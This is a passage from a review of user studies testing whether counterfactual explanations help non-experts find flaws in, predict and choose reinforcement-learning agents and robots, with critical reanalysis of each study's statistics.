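These results may not carry over to robots. The agents choose among five or six actions, while a robot arm outputs a continuous velocity for every joint. Almost everything that matters in the game is visible on the screen, but a robot's camera can't show how heavy a mug is. The agents learned by trial and error from a reward, whereas an operator may have taught the robot herself. Approving a bad agent also caused no physical damage in the tests, but approving a bad robot skill could.

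### Spotting a planted flaw

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) wanted a tool for acceptance testing by non-experts. The user would watch a replay of the agent and, at key moments, ask for a picture of the same scene with the smallest change that would make the agent act differently.

The agent's network condenses each game frame into 256 numbers and then turns these into a probability for each action. To find a counterfactual, Olson and colleagues search for similar numbers that favour another action. In simplified notation, they minimise

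‖z′ − z‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

Here z is the condensed version of the current frame, z′ is the altered version, and p(a′) is the probability that the agent takes the desired action a′ given z′. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely. An additional autoencoder restricts the search to values that resemble those in real play.

A generator then draws the picture from the new action probabilities and a short code for the original frame. If the code described the whole frame, the generator could redraw the original without using the probabilities. Another network is therefore trained to predict the action probabilities from the code, and the encoder that produces the code is trained to make those predictions fail. The code then describes only the parts of the scene that don't affect the agent's choice, so the generator has to use the probabilities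 for the rest.

The test used Space Invaders, in which a ship shoots at aliens and shelters behind barriers. One agent played normally. The other had learned with the ship masked out of its view, but scored almost as well. Olson and colleagues had tried other flaws first, but people could spot those by watching. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time hiding.

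Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They said which agent had a malfunction, or that they couldn't tell, and whether it was blind to aliens, bullets, the ship or barriers. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and noted after each one what the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a tally of their notes and answered the same questions again.

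Half of the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The other half saw real frames, which the system chose from 25 million recorded ones by finding the most similar frame where the agent had acted differently. Each group had 30 people:

| Answer | Generated: before | Generated: after | Nearest real frame: before | Nearest real frame: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed agent | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
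| Picked the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Picked the flawed agent and named its flaw | 0 | 18 (60%) | 0 | 5 (17%) |

The improvement with generated counterfactuals is unlikely to be chance. The same people answered twice, so the right test compares each person's two answers. Even if people had changed their answers in the way least favourable to the method, these totals would give a p-value of about 0.02. A second look can't explain the improvement either, because the other group also had one and did worse.

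In that group, the real frames made more people unsure but didn't increase the number of wrong answers, which stayed at nine. Olson and colleagues conclude from this result that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation". But for an operator, being unsure is safer than being wrongly certain, because she can test the robot further before she approves it.

The generated pictures worked because the aliens and bullets changed but the ship never did, which a participant could notice over ten pictures. If the agent can't see the ship, moving the ship won't alter its action, so the search for a small change leaves the ship where it is. The nearest real frame often differed in many ways at once, and sometimes the ship had moved, which hid the flaw. Similarly, if a robot ignored the handle of a mug, counterfactual pictures would never turn the handle.

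No one found this flaw from the videos alone. Before the explanations, 36 participants picked the right agent, but none of them named the ship, although about nine would have by guessing at random among the four objects. This may be because it is hard to believe that an agent can play well without knowing where it is. Counterfactuals could be most useful for flaws like this, which people wouldn't think to test for.

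The 90% figure still overstates how well an operator would do. Participants knew that exactly one of two agents was flawed, whereas an operator usually has a single skill model and no sound one to compare it with. In a standard model of such comparisons, each agent gives the viewer a noisy impression of how faulty it is, and the viewer picks the one that seems worse. Under this model, a viewer who is right about 90% of pairs and has no bias toward approving or rejecting would judge about 82% of single agents correctly, and so would approve nearly one flawed agent in five.

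The researchers also adjusted the generator to make changes more visible for the flawed agent. They could do this because they knew which agent was flawed. Some participants may have responded to this difference in the pictures.

### Pictures that helped although they were mostly wrong

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, later trained Olson and colleagues' method on the same two Space Invaders agents and fed the altered frames back to the agents. The normal agent took the requested action in only 18% of cases and the flawed one in 17%, about as often as if they had chosen randomly among the game's six actions.

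The check itself may explain part of this result. The agents normally see four consecutive frames, which lets them tell where bullets are heading, but Huber and colleagues had only one altered frame and repeated it four times. Their own method reached 70% and 53% under the same conditions, so the repetition can't be the whole explanation. They point out that nothing in Olson and colleagues' training ensures that the final picture produces the requested action.

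A picture of this kind could therefore help people find the blind spot even when the agent would not act as the picture implies, because participants only had to notice which objects changed across many pictures. An operator who concluded from one picture that the agent would turn left if a certain alien were gone would usually be wrong. She may make the same mistake with a robot if the pictures look convincing. In a separate test, 30 people rated how real the frames looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The generated counterfactuals averaged 4.00 and the real frames averaged 4.97.

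### Describing an agent's strategy

Huber and colleagues asked whether counterfactuals also help people understand agents that have no defect but pursue different aims. Their method treats each action as a category of images, much as an image translator might treat horses and zebras. For an agent that plays Pacman, frames where it goes left form one category and frames where it goes right form another. A generator takes a frame and a desired action, and redraws the frame to fit that action's category.

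During training, the generator is penalized if a second network can distinguish its output from real frames, if that network assigns the output to the wrong action, or if translating the output back doesn't restore the original frame. The last penalty discourages needless changes. The second network learns to predict the agent's action from examples, so it acts as a surrogate model. In one of Huber and colleagues' examples, Pacman doesn't take the shortest way to a pill. With a ghost removed in the counterfactual, the agent would take the direct route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

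The user study used three Pacman agents trained on different rewards. One received the usual game score, which rewards eating blue ghosts most. Another received points only for power pills, and the third received a point for each step it survived. Participants saw five frames per agent with the action it took, then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point if they named the right object and no wrong one. Selecting Pacman himself did not count as wrong.

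Participants without counterfactuals averaged 0.80 out of 3 points. Those with Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals averaged 1.18, and those with the new ones averaged 1.65. The last group scored significantly higher than the group without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the group with Olson and colleagues' (p = 0.038), but still identified the key object for only slightly more than half of the agents.

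The groups were not quite comparable. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each and excluded those who never looked at a counterfactual, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. This left 30 people in the group without counterfactuals, 28 in the group with the older method and 23 in the group with the new one. People in the first group couldn't be excluded for not looking at a counterfactual, so careless participants were more likely to stay in it. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the average for the new method would still be 1.27 if all seven excluded people had scored zero.

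### Predicting the next action

In *RACCER*, the user's task was to predict what an agent would do. Its counterfactuals are states that the agent could actually get to from the present one. Starting from the present state, the method tries sequences of actions in a simulator and gives each sequence a score that adds up three quantities:

- Reachability: the number of actions needed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
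- Fidelity: 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself.
- Stochastic certainty: 1 minus the share of repeated simulations in which the agent ends up taking the desired action.

Lower values are better for all three, despite their names. Suppose the search allows up to 20 actions, and the agent has an 80% chance of choosing each action in a sequence. A two-action sequence that works in half of the simulations scores 0.10 + 0.36 + 0.50 = 0.96. A four-action sequence that works in 90% of them scores 0.20 + 0.59 + 0.10 = 0.89. The method ranks the longer sequence higher because it works more often.

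Trying every sequence would take too long, so the search builds a tree of possible futures. It mostly extends the branches that have scored well so far but sometimes explores neglected ones. Every state it finds obeys the rules of the game, and the agent would take the requested action there. However, the search found no counterfactual for 123 of 500 test questions. In 80 of these cases, the agent would never have taken the requested action, and in the other 43, the search missed a counterfactual that existed.

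The user study took place on a 5 × 5 grid where an agent has to shoot a dragon. Trees and walls can block its way and grow back. The researchers recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. Participants saw ten situations for each of two agents, with counterfactuals that showed when the agent would chop or shoot instead. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without explanations.

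People who had seen *RACCER*'s counterfactuals predicted 76.19% of actions correctly, compared with 70.94% for those who had seen counterfactuals from Huber and colleagues' method (p = 0.0185). This difference is about one question in twenty. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it can't show how much either method added to watching the agent act in ten situations. *RACCER* also had an advantage because the other method was designed for images and produced impossible grids in about a quarter of cases.

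### Choosing an agent for a job

Both studies then asked participants to choose between agents, which is closer to an operator's decision. In the Pacman study, participants compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play for them if they wanted points and which if they wanted to survive. They could see the frames, the explanations and their own earlier descriptions. The three groups did not differ significantly on this task, although people with the new counterfactuals had described the agents' strategies better in the previous one.

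Huber and colleagues explain that knowing an agent's strategy isn't enough to predict its score if one doesn't know the game well. The agent trained to avoid ghosts survived for 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points, while the agent trained on the usual game score survived for 708 steps and scored 2,036. People tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will earn more points, so a participant could correctly work out that the first agent avoids ghosts and still choose it as the higher scorer.

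On the grid, one agent avoided costly actions such as chopping down walls, and the other tried to finish quickly. Participants had to say which they would use to save costs and which to save time. Those who had seen *RACCER*'s counterfactuals were right 53.17% of the time, compared with 58.62% for the other group, and the difference was not significant. With two answers per person, that is 67 of 126 answers compared with 68 of 116. Neither group did clearly better than chance, although participants had correctly predicted most of the agents' actions a few minutes earlier.

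Any competent agent would probably take the same action in most situations on the grid. For example, both agents shoot if the dragon is in line and nothing blocks the shot. A participant can predict these actions without noticing how the agents differ, but choosing between the agents depends on what they do in the rare moments when a wall blocks the shot.

Participants' satisfaction was a poor guide to how much they had learned, so an operator might switch off a display that was helping her. In the Pacman study, people without counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.20 for those with Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals, even though the group with counterfactuals scored higher on the strategy task. The new counterfactuals didn't raise satisfaction either. Huber and colleagues suggest that the extra mental effort, visual flaws in the pictures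 and the lack of interaction put people off.

### Repairing a failure

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, tested whether people could work out how an agent should have acted to avoid a crash. They argue that an altered picture can be useless for this, because it may show that a car would not have crashed in the left lane even though another vehicle kept it from moving there. Their method instead searches for a different sequence of actions starting a few steps before the crash.

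A sequence of actions qualifies only if it avoids the crash when the other cars behave exactly as they did in the original run, which makes it a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. Among these, the method favours sequences that make few and small changes to the original actions and leave the early ones unchanged. It also repeats the run with different traffic and favours sequences that still avoid a crash. No single sequence is likely to be best on every criterion, so an evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates candidates and returns several with different trade-offs. The method found a sequence that avoided the crash in 89% of 247 simulated highway crashes.

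Sixty non-experts studied ten car crashes with explanations. One group's explanations showed which action to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other group's showed only which action to change. All participants then saw nine new crashes without explanations and had to find the action responsible for each one and a replacement that would have prevented it.

| | Action and replacement shown | Only the action shown |
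|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Participants who had seen the replacements were no better at either task. But they reported significantly more confidence in their understanding (p = 0.0342), and rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable. Gajcin and Dusparic find this worrying because people may rely confidently on a system they don't understand.

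The result is limited because both groups received an explanation, so the study can't show whether either explanation is better than none. The test also measured what people had learned from earlier crashes, whereas someone with the explanation for the current crash could read the replacement from it. Gajcin and Dusparic chose test crashes that only one alternative sequence would have prevented, although their method is designed to offer several.

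### Why success at one task did not bring success at the next

The four tasks require different kinds of reasoning:

| Task | What the person has to work out | Did counterfactuals help? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a planted flaw | Which object never changes | Yes, if the pictures stayed close to the original |
| Describe a strategy | Which object matters most to the agent | Yes, but people still made many mistakes |
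| Choose an agent | Which strategy suits the goal | No measurable benefit |
| Repair a failure | Which earlier action to change, and to what | No benefit from seeing the replacement |

To recognise the blind Space Invaders agent, participants looked for the same sign in each picture, without having to think ahead. To describe a strategy, they had to combine several changes into an account of the agent's goal. To choose an agent, they also had to work out what that strategy leads to over a whole game, which a counterfactual for a single moment doesn't show.

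Gajcin and Dusparic think the longer chain of events involved in repair may explain their result, because earlier studies showed people one state at a time. Their method looks back over five actions, and the agent has five options at each step, so there are 20 ways to change one action and 3,124 ways to change one or more. For each change, a participant has to imagine where her own car and all the others would have gone. An explanation such as "slow down at the second step" is true for one arrangement of traffic and doesn't give her a rule for the next.

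This account is plausible, but the experiments don't prove it, because the four studies differed in their games, participants, comparison groups and counterfactual methods. Only the Pacman and grid studies show the same people improving on one task without improving on another. To test the pattern properly, researchers would have to give one group all four tasks with the same agents.

An operator's task also differs from all four. To judge whether a skill is valid, she has to recognise what the robot depends on and then decide whether that will cause trouble where she will use it. She probably knows her own kitchen better than the participants knew Pacman, which should help with the second step. But if the trouble only develops over several movements, she faces a long chain of events, as did the people who tried to prevent the crashes.

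### Beyond simple environments

More recent studies have used richer tasks, though mostly still in simulation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested 70 people with a simulated robot that makes coffee. The robot operates on a 15 × 15 grid and follows invented recipes, some of which use lava, so that participants can't rely on common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object.

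Their explanation shows what the scene should have looked like for the robot to act as the user wanted. The agent already has a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The researchers trained a second model on the same recordings in reverse, so that it predicts the previous state. The first model predicts the result of the desired action, and the second works back from that result to a state from which the robot would normally have reached it.

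All 70 participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw the expected scene beside each snapshot. Participants had to identify what had happened by picking one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. Singh and colleagues report that the expected scenes significantly improved understanding. They also report higher satisfaction and trust, and less mental effort.

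This shows that people can diagnose a failure when the system places the real scene next to the one the robot needed. As in Peng and colleagues' study, the comparison nearly gives participants the answer. The robot was also deliberately trained on only one layout, which makes the expected scene easy to predict. All four scenarios ended in failure or an inefficient run, so the study didn't test whether participants would have approved a sound robot. Higher trust would be a bad sign if it meant trust in this robot, but one questionnaire item asks about "the tool", so some participants may have been rating the explanations.

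Flaws that appear only under certain conditions are harder to find. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated driving agent that behaves normally until a trigger event, then tries to hit other cars. Participants with some knowledge of computer science had to find the trigger, either by making their own queries or by watching a summary of the agent's behaviour. With eight people in one group and five in the other, the study was too small to settle which approach works better. Still, the task is closer to diagnosing a robot that works well until someone moves the bowl.

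Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, used a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The agent decides how many bikes to move between five stations, based on 38 features such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. Most earlier studies that tested people used simple environments such as grids and Atari games. Gajcin and colleagues write that all earlier counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents were limited to such environments, which is an overstatement because Gjærum and colleagues had already explained a simulated docking vessel.

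The researchers compared Huber and colleagues' method, adapted to work with lists of numbers, with three versions of *RACCER*. All four found a counterfactual for 99% of the 100 situations tested. They differed in other ways:

| Method | Preparation | Time per counterfactual | Features changed | Plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | About 16 hours | Under a millisecond | 69% | 82% |
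| RACCER with tree search | None | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance, which searches future actions | None | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind, which searches past actions | None | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

The fast method produced impossible situations in 18% of cases, such as a station with more bikes than spaces. The other methods avoid this by searching in the simulator, but they need a simulator that can return to any earlier state. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this function to the bike simulator. Adding it to a robot simulator would be harder, because the simulator would have to recreate the position and motion of every object the robot might touch.

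Even the method that changed the fewest features altered about 12 of the 38 at once. In Space Invaders, participants could see at a glance that the ship had stayed where it was, but someone running a bike scheme would have to read a dozen changed numbers. The researchers didn't test the explanations with users, which they list as a limitation.

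## Tests of whether people can predict what a robot will do

People in the *RACCER* study could predict most of an agent's actions but could not reliably choose the right agent for a job. Other researchers have tested prediction with robots. In three of these studies, the robot moved around a small simulated grid. In another, a real robot greeted people in the entrance hall of a university building.

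### Showing people what they don't expect

A person watching a robot usually has some idea of what it will do next. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) treats the behaviour she expects as the counterfactual. The robot gives the demonstrations and the person learns from them, which reverses the roles in learning from demonstration. She learns most when the robot does something she didn't expect, so the system looks for demonstrations that differ strongly from her expectations.

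In one example, a delivery robot loses 3 points for crossing mud and 1 point for each action. In one demonstration, it takes two extra actions to go around some mud. A person watching can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions, but not how much larger. If more mud lies in the way and the detour takes four extra actions, she may expect the robot to go around again. It drives straight through, because it would lose 4 points for the detour and loses only 3 for crossing. From the two demonstrations, she can work out that the penalty for mud is equal to that for two to four actions.

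To choose demonstrations automatically, the system needs a model of the learner. Lee and colleagues assume that people learn by inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from behaviour the reward that would explain it. They also assume that the learner knows how the task works and which features affect the reward, such as mud and the number of actions. She lacks only the weights, which are the points attached to each feature. The system then proceeds as follows:

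1. It starts with all the weights the person might believe in. In the study, it assumed only that she already expects actions to cost something.
2. It draws a random sample of weights from this set.
3. For each sampled set of weights, it works out which path would earn the most points. A person with that belief would expect this path.
4. It compares the expected path with the path the robot would really take. Each difference rules out some weights.
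5. It calculates how far each possible demonstration would shrink the set of beliefs, and shows the one that shrinks it most.
6. It updates the set and repeats the process until no demonstration would shrink it further.

The comparison in step 4 uses the condition

w · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0

where w is the list of weights, and each μ adds up the features along a path. The condition states that the robot's path must earn at least as much as the expected one. When the robot drives through the mud, its path has one more mud crossing and four fewer actions than the detour. With an action weight of −1, the mud weight must therefore be at least −4.

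The baseline was an earlier method by the same researchers. It produced alternatives by changing one of the robot's actions and then letting the robot continue as usual. On some of these paths, the robot avoids the mud and later drives through it, which no set of weights would explain and few people would expect.

The rule in step 5 can start with a difficult lesson. Suppose the person thinks any mud penalty from 0 to 10 actions is equally likely. The short detour rules out penalties below 2, leaving 80% of the range, while the drive through the mud rules out penalties above 4, leaving 40%. The system would therefore show the drive through the mud first, before she has any sign that the robot ever avoids mud.

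Lee and colleagues tested 216 people online with three grid tasks, using abstract shapes so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about things like mud. For each task, participants watched five or seven demonstrations and then predicted the robot's path in six new layouts. A layout counted as easy if many of the weights a learner might still consider possible would lead her to the right path, and hard if few would. This measure of difficulty worked well, since participants predicted the right path in 86% of easy layouts, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones.

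The demonstrations chosen to contradict expectations lowered scores on easy tests from 90% to 83% (p = .002) and raised them on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = .048). Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two methods. Participants reported more mental effort with the new method. Lee and colleagues suggest that participants may not have understood the first few demonstrations because these were too far from what they expected.

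A closer look at the groups supports this. Half of the participants with each method also saw the features introduced gradually, for example mud and actions before battery charging:

| How the system chose demonstrations | Features introduced gradually? | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | 91% | 39% |
| Baseline | Yes | 88% | 35% |
| From the person's expectations | No | 75% | 42% |
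| From the person's expectations | Yes | 91% | 45% |

The drop on easy tests came entirely from people who saw surprising demonstrations about all the features at once. Those who saw surprising demonstrations in a gradual order did as well on easy tests as any other group, although they reported the most mental effort. The four groups did not differ significantly on hard tests.

An operator would value more accurate predictions on hard tests, because in those layouts the robot does what few people would expect. But with 45% accuracy, she would still be wrong about more than half of them.

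A follow-up paper, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), attributes the earlier drop to lessons that moved on too quickly. Its new system teaches one new fact at a time and tests the person after each lesson. If she gets an answer wrong, it shows her the correct path, gives another demonstration and tests her again. It also updates its model of her beliefs from her answers, whereas the 2022 system assumed that she had learned what each demonstration implied. In a user study, the new system lowered regret, the number of points that a predicted path would lose relative to the robot's real one, by 43% compared with a baseline. People's wrong predictions therefore lost fewer points, though people did not necessarily make fewer of them.

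### Showing teachers where their robot fails

*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024) found that, at first, knowing what they have shown a robot hardly helps people predict what it will do. In the study, which was conducted at Monash University and appeared in a journal in 2025, people taught a robot to reach goals on a grid and then predicted what it had learned.

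Participants demonstrated the task by steering the robot from starting points they chose to one of two goals. They had to steer it to the preferred goal if it could get there within a given number of actions, and to the other goal if it couldn't. After every five demonstrations, the system inferred a reward for each square of the grid and calculated a policy from those rewards.

The system then ran this policy in simulation from different squares. It counted a run as successful if the robot stopped where one of the teacher's demonstrations had ended. It showed the teacher five runs, with the same proportion of failures as the full set, rounded up to a whole number of runs. If 95% of runs succeed, she therefore sees one failure. Five runs picked at random would all succeed 77% of the time, and she might conclude that the robot had nothing left to learn. The method only needs to run the policy,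 so it would work with other learning algorithms too.

Of the 26 participants, one group saw these runs after each round of teaching and the other saw them only at the end of the study. After the first and last rounds, everyone predicted the robot's next action from five random squares and which goal, if any, it would reach from five others. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of five. The goal scores leave out six people because of a data processing error.

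| Prediction | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action, after the first round | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| Next action, after the last round | 3.31 | 4.00 |
| Goal, after the first round | 1.90 | 3.30 |
| Goal, after the last round | 3.90 | 4.80 |

All four differences were significant. After the first round, people without feedback could barely predict where the robot would go, even though they had just given it five demonstrations. Their scores on the goal question were close to the average of 1.67 correct answers expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

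The first-round scores are also the fairest comparison, because everyone had given the same number of demonstrations. By the last round, people with feedback had usually taught their robots better. All of their robots reached a goal from every square, while some of the other robots still got stuck. A robot that always reaches a goal is probably easier to predict, so the last-round scores may partly reflect how well the robots had been taught.

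Seeing the runs helped participants teach because it showed them which parts of the grid they had neglected. One realised that the robot would not learn everything from demonstrations that started on one side. Participants without feedback saw only a performance figure that sometimes stopped rising, and one reported giving up. Yet those with feedback did not feel that they understood the robot better, and were more certain of their predictions only for the final goals, so Gu and colleagues would have missed most of the benefit if they had relied on questionnaires.

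Most participants considered themselves fairly experienced with robotics, and the grid was small enough for five runs to cover much of it. An arm with seven joints can fail in many more ways, and its operator may see that it fails without knowing why. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tests a system that describes the problem in words instead. The system looks for a feature that varies widely across demonstrations, such as the distance to an object, because the person may not have paid attention to it. It then names the feature in a sentence and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real Franka arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after receiving such a sentence than after only watching the robot.

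### Learning from other people's mistakes

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) applied a technique from mathematics teaching, in which pupils explain and correct a wrong solution, using the lessons from Lee and colleagues' follow-up. Their system calculates what a learner might wrongly expect, but Narayan used wrong answers that earlier participants had given. If most of those who failed a test had drawn the same wrong path, she used that path as the erroneous example. Otherwise she looked for a misconception that several wrong paths shared, such as the belief that crossing mud is penalized less than taking two actions.

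The study had three conditions. All participants watched the same demonstrations and worked on the same practice layouts, but the exercises differed:

- In the control condition, participants predicted the robot's path.
- In the self-explanation condition, they predicted the path and explained their reasoning.
- In the erroneous-example condition, they saw a wrong path, explained the error, drew the correct path and explained that too.

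Each participant learned about a taxi robot on a 4 × 3 grid and a robot on a 6 × 5 grid that could pick up a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its actions. Participants who got an exercise wrong saw the correct path beside their own. They took one test immediately afterward and another 24 to 36 hours later. The second test measured retention, because incorrect examples in classrooms tend to improve memory more than immediate performance.

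The condition had no significant effect on either test, whether Narayan counted correct paths (p = .53 and .87) or measured regret (p = .70 and .93). The task mattered more than the condition. On the immediate test, participants did much better with the taxi than with the skateboard, where the costs were closer together.

People in the self-explanation and erroneous-example conditions gave slightly more correct answers on the later test than on the first, while those in the control condition gave fewer. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but the changes did not differ significantly between conditions either (p = .59 for correct paths). Only 39 people took part, and 30 returned for the later test. The self-explanation condition lost five of its 13 participants, so a few unusual people could have produced the trend. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need 20 to 40 people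 per condition.

The written explanations are more informative than the scores. Two coders sorted 363 of them by type of reasoning. Of the 25 people who had to explain themselves, 15 mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, such as whether a green square was worth the extra distance. These 15 generally predicted the robot's behavior better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. This gives some support to the learner model in step 3 of Lee and colleagues' method, at least for a majority of people. It doesn't show that teaching the others to reason this way would help, since more careful participants may both think about costs and score higher.

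### Explanations from a robot in an entrance hall

Participants in online studies have agreed to sit and learn about a robot. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, instead left a social robot called ARI in a university building for four days and tested passers-by who chose to approach it. The robot detects people with a camera and gives each of them a score:

score = confidence that the camera has detected the person's body × engagement

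A person's engagement score depends on how far they are from the robot, ARI, and whether they and ARI are looking at each other. ARI waves at the person with the highest score if that score is above a threshold. Otherwise it greets nobody in particular.

To explain a decision, the system uses a causal model of these rules. It changes one variable at a time, recalculates everything that depends on it, and checks whether the robot would have decided differently. It looks for a threshold that separates all the values that give the real decision from all those that give a different one. Suppose Anna has a body confidence of 0.8 and an engagement of 0.75, so her score is 0.6, while Ben's is 0.5. If Anna's engagement fell below 0.625, her score would drop below Ben's and the robot would greet him instead. The explanation is that the robot greeted Anna because her engagement was above 0.625. A template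 turns this into an ordinary sentence.

Each of the 92 participants saw a photograph of the moment before they approached, with one of three texts:

- 30 people read only what the robot had done, such as trying to get Person A to talk to it.
- 31 people also read the reason, such as that Person A was looking at it.
- 31 people read the reason and a counterfactual statement, such as that it would have tried Person B if Person A had been looking away.

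Participants then imagined another person, Bob, in the same scene and chose what the robot would do if something about him were different. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. Participants who received a reason averaged 0.23, compared with 0.06 for those who received none and 0.03 for those who received both the reason and the counterfactual statement. Love and colleagues report that the reason significantly improved prediction and that adding the counterfactual statement significantly worsened it.

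The reported averages support this much less strongly than the paper's p-values do. With standard deviations of about 0.9, an ordinary t-test gives p-values of about 0.47 for the gain and 0.39 for the loss. Love and colleagues used a regression, which may have treated the data differently, but judging by the averages alone, the three groups could easily be equally good at predicting the robot.

If the loss is real, it could have several causes. Love and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have given people too much to take in, particularly as they had interrupted their day to take the test. It may also have given them a false idea of the robot's intentions. Someone who reads that the robot would have turned to Person C under other conditions might think that it wanted to talk to C all along. The test could have added to the confusion, because participants had to set aside one imaginary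 situation and think about another with Bob in it. Love and colleagues did not measure workload or confusion, so they can't tell which of these mattered. They note that van der Waa and colleagues also found no significant gain in prediction from contrasting rules.

The system used counterfactuals to find the reason even when it didn't display them, so the search may help an operator even if reading the counterfactual doesn't. She might do better with "the arm stopped because the bowl was more than 60 cm away" alone than with a further sentence about what the arm would have done at 55 cm.

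### When the controller is written by hand

Love and colleagues could trace each decision to its causes because the greeting rules were only a few lines long. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) extends the approach to behaviour trees, which programmers commonly use to organise larger sets of robot behaviours.

A behaviour tree runs its parts from left to right. In a sequence, each part runs only if the one before it succeeded, while in a fallback, each part runs only if the one before it failed. A kitchen robot might have a sequence that finds a mug, grasps it and pours. The grasp could be a fallback that tries the handle, then the rim. If the robot didn't pour because both grasps failed, a program can find that cause from the tree, without learning a surrogate model from data.

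The tree doesn't show which variables each part reads and changes, or how the variables affect one another, so designers also have to specify this. The system combines this information with the tree to build a causal model. When the user asks why the robot did one thing instead of another, the system restores the recorded situation, changes each possible cause in turn and recalculates the decision. If no single change leads to the alternative, it tries two changes together. In one example, a robot ends a memory exercise because its estimate of the user's frustration is 0.8. At 0.7 or lower, it would have repeated the sequence for the user.

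Love and colleagues tested the method by changing one variable in a simulation and checking whether the system listed it as a cause of the new behaviour. The system listed it in all 687 cases where the change affected a randomly generated tree, and in all 196 such cases in a simulated memory exercise. In the memory exercise, two fairly small language models given the same information named the right variable in only 6% to 53% of cases, though larger models might do better.

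A perfect score is less impressive here because the causal model contained the same rules as the simulation and the search tried every allowed change. With a real user, the designers' assumptions about frustration could be wrong. The system also returned about ten explanations per question in the memory exercise, and sometimes as many as 37, so a user might not recognise the important one. The researchers have not yet tested it with people. Each explanation combines a reason with a counterfactual statement, and that combination brought no benefit in the entrance hall test.

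For a learned skill, the method could explain only part of the robot's behavior. If the grasp in the kitchen robot's tree is a neural network, the system can establish that the robot tried the rim because the grasp by the handle failed. It could not explain why the handle slipped, because that depends on the network and the mug, and no programmer wrote down the structure of either. The method also assumes that the same situation always leads to the same result, which is not true of real grasps.

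### Correct predictions and wrong acceptances

Prediction matters for validity because an operator who can predict how the arm will move when the bowl is further back can compare that movement with what the task requires. But none of these studies asked participants to make that comparison. Lee and colleagues asked people whether the demonstrations had helped them understand the "best strategy" in the game, and marked their predictions as correct when they matched the robot's path. The participants were learning to agree with the robot, whereas an operator sometimes has to reject what it does. For example, she may correctly predict that a delivery robot will drive through the mud, but should reject that behavior if the parcels have to stay clean.

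The success measure in the Monash study has a similar limitation. Gu and colleagues counted a run as successful if it ended at any goal the person had demonstrated, even if the robot could have reached one the person preferred. A robot could score 100% while often choosing the wrong goal, and its teacher could predict each of those choices.

Someone could correctly predict a robot's motion and still approve a dangerous skill. In an example from Merker and colleagues, a person teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table, concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. Her demonstrations pass a laptop at different distances, so the robot doesn't learn how far to stay from it and later carries the cup uncomfortably close. She might predict that path to the centimetre, because some of her demonstrations followed it, and approve the skill because the cup stays upright.

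Researchers could detect such errors by asking after each prediction whether the behaviour would be acceptable, and by including some behaviour they know to be unsafe.

A prompt like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", from Merker and colleagues' system, may help because it directs the operator's attention to the danger as well as to the robot's behaviour. Their system, like Peng and colleagues', works only for features listed in advance.

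## Alternative trajectories that expose a learned reward

A robot that has not learned to keep coffee away from a laptop will look safe on any table where its usual path doesn't pass near the laptop. The fault appears only when the safe path is longer or harder. An operator might find the fault sooner if she could inspect what the robot has learned to aim for as well as how it moves.

Many robots train or plan to maximize the total score from a reward function, which rates each state or action. In reward learning, the robot infers this function from data about what a person wants, such as demonstrations or choices between two motions.

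Good runs do not show whether a robot has learned the right reward, because many reward functions lead to the same path in one scene and to different paths when someone rearranges the objects on the table. A policy can also behave well for a while after the robot has learned a bad reward, because the policy has not yet trained enough to exploit that reward.

### Two paths from one starting point

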